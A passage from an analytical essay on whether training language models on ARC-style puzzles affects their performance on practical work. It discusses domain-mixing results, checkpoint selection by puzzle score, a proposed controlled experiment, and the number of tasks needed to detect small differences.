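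Liu and colleagues found no such loss when they added logic tasks to mathematics and code. Cheng and colleagues report that a mixture of all six domains did about as well on each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. But the mixture had six times as many problems as each single-domain set, so the result shows that the domains don't interfere much with one another, not that problems from one can replace problems from another without loss.

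Computing power may cost less than the engineers' time. Somebody has to write a generator and a checker for every kind of puzzle, and both can contain mistakes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes repairs to Enigmata. Its crossword puzzles contained made-up filler letters, so the researchers removed them. The checkers for two other kinds of puzzle accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, so a model trained with them would get no reward for some correct answers. Engineers could use the time they spend looking for these faults to build realistic office tasks instead.

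A developer may reasonably train a model on puzzles even if this displaces some other training. Puzzles are easy to generate in unlimited numbers, while realistic professional tasks require experts. If a company has more computing power than its supply of good professional tasks can use, puzzles may displace very little.

### Choosing the version with the best puzzle score

Even without puzzle training, ARC-AGI scores can affect how well a released model performs at work, because developers produce many versions of a model and choose which one to release. If they give the scores too much weight, they may reject a version that is better at work.

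Cheng and colleagues showed how such a choice can go wrong in an experiment that used mathematics instead of puzzles. They trained two copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, one on a broad set of mathematics problems and the other mainly on hard ones.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mathematics | 15.8% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 11.1% |
| Mainly hard mathematics | 21.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 10.7% |

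A developer who chose between the two copies by AIME score would release the second, which is nine points worse than the first at writing short programs. The second copy may not have lost any ability compared with the original model, which scored 70.1% on HumanEval in Li and colleagues' tests.

If a developer chooses a model version by its puzzle score, the loss in work performance depends on how closely puzzle and work scores are correlated among the candidates. Suppose there are ten versions whose work scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of ten values drawn from a bell curve is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the version with the best work score will be about 3.1 points above average. The version with the best puzzle score will be only about 0.9 points above average at work if the two scores have a correlation of 0.3, and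 about 0.9 points below average if the correlation is −0.3.

No public evidence shows that a company has chosen a model by its puzzle score. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers scored lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the one it had announced, so OpenAI at least did not insist on the highest score. Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing a model by its average score across many tests, as Cheng and colleagues did in their main transfer experiments. They tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average over 13 tests. Choosing this way can make training look safer than it is, because it discards any version in which other skills have collapsed.

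### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare two copies of one model, with ARC puzzles in only one copy's training. Mehta and colleagues' training set could serve as a starting point:

1. Take an open model that is already fairly good at coding and office tasks, and make two copies.
2. Train one copy on realistic coding and office tasks. Train the other on the same kinds of task, but spend a fifth of its computing power on ARC puzzles.
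3. Stop both when they have used the same total computing power, and choose the final version of each by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Test both on hidden ARC puzzles, to confirm that the second copy has learned to solve them.
5. Test both on repository repairs and professional tasks, with human evaluators who don't know which copy did the work.

When comparing training on puzzles with training on repository tasks, it is better to match the amount of computation than the number of tasks or training steps. A repository task can take an agent hundreds of actions, while a grid puzzle requires a single answer, so one repository task may take as much computation as many puzzles.

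A third copy that spent the same fifth of its training on mathematics would make the results easier to interpret. If the puzzle copy and the mathematics copy both beat the first copy, variety in training probably helped. If only the puzzle copy did, something about the puzzles themselves would be useful at work.

The experiment doesn't require the budget of a leading company. Mehta and colleagues went through their 1,700 tasks only once and trained only a small set of parameters added to a trillion-parameter model. Companies that already train on ARC-style puzzles could run the experiment by training one copy of a model without the puzzles. OpenAI may already have such results for the early version of o3.

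### How many tasks it would take

A difference of two percentage points in success rate would interest a customer but is hard to detect. If both copies succeed about half the time and each attempts a separate set of tasks, the study needs about 9,800 tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Giving both copies the same tasks is much more efficient, because tasks that both complete or both fail don't affect the comparison. The approximate number of tasks is

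n = 7.85 × b ÷ d²

where d is the difference to detect and b is the share of tasks that only one of the two copies completes. The constant 7.85 comes from the 80% chance and the 5% standard. For a two-point difference, d is 0.02.

| Share of tasks that only one copy completes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 30% | 5,900 |

Existing tests of work are much smaller. If 20% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems were solved by one copy but not the other, the smallest difference that one attempt per problem could reliably detect would be about 5.6 percentage points. On the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, it would be about 5.7 points even if that share were only 10%.

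Repeated attempts can partly make up for the shortage of tasks, because a model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on the next. If all the disagreement between the two copies were due to this kind of chance, eight attempts per problem would cut the requirement from 3,900 tasks to about 490, so SWE-bench Verified would be large enough. That would take 8,000 attempts across the two copies, which is practical for software with automatic tests but expensive where experts have to judge each piece of work. If the copies are instead good at different problems, more attempts will help less and the study will need more tasks.

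Training is also partly random, so two models trained on identical data can get different scores. If such models typically differ from their average by one point, detecting a two-point effect takes about four training runs of each mixture, even with perfectly accurate tests. The study of cellular automata used four runs per group, but Liu and colleagues' comparison of mixtures used one run per mixture.

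The forgone gain estimated from Mehta and colleagues' results, about 0.9 points, is smaller than the two points assumed here. Detecting a one-point difference takes four times as many tasks and four times as many training runs as detecting a two-point difference. A single comparison on one of today's tests of work could therefore rule out a collapse in practical skill, but not the small losses or gains that puzzle training is more likely to cause.
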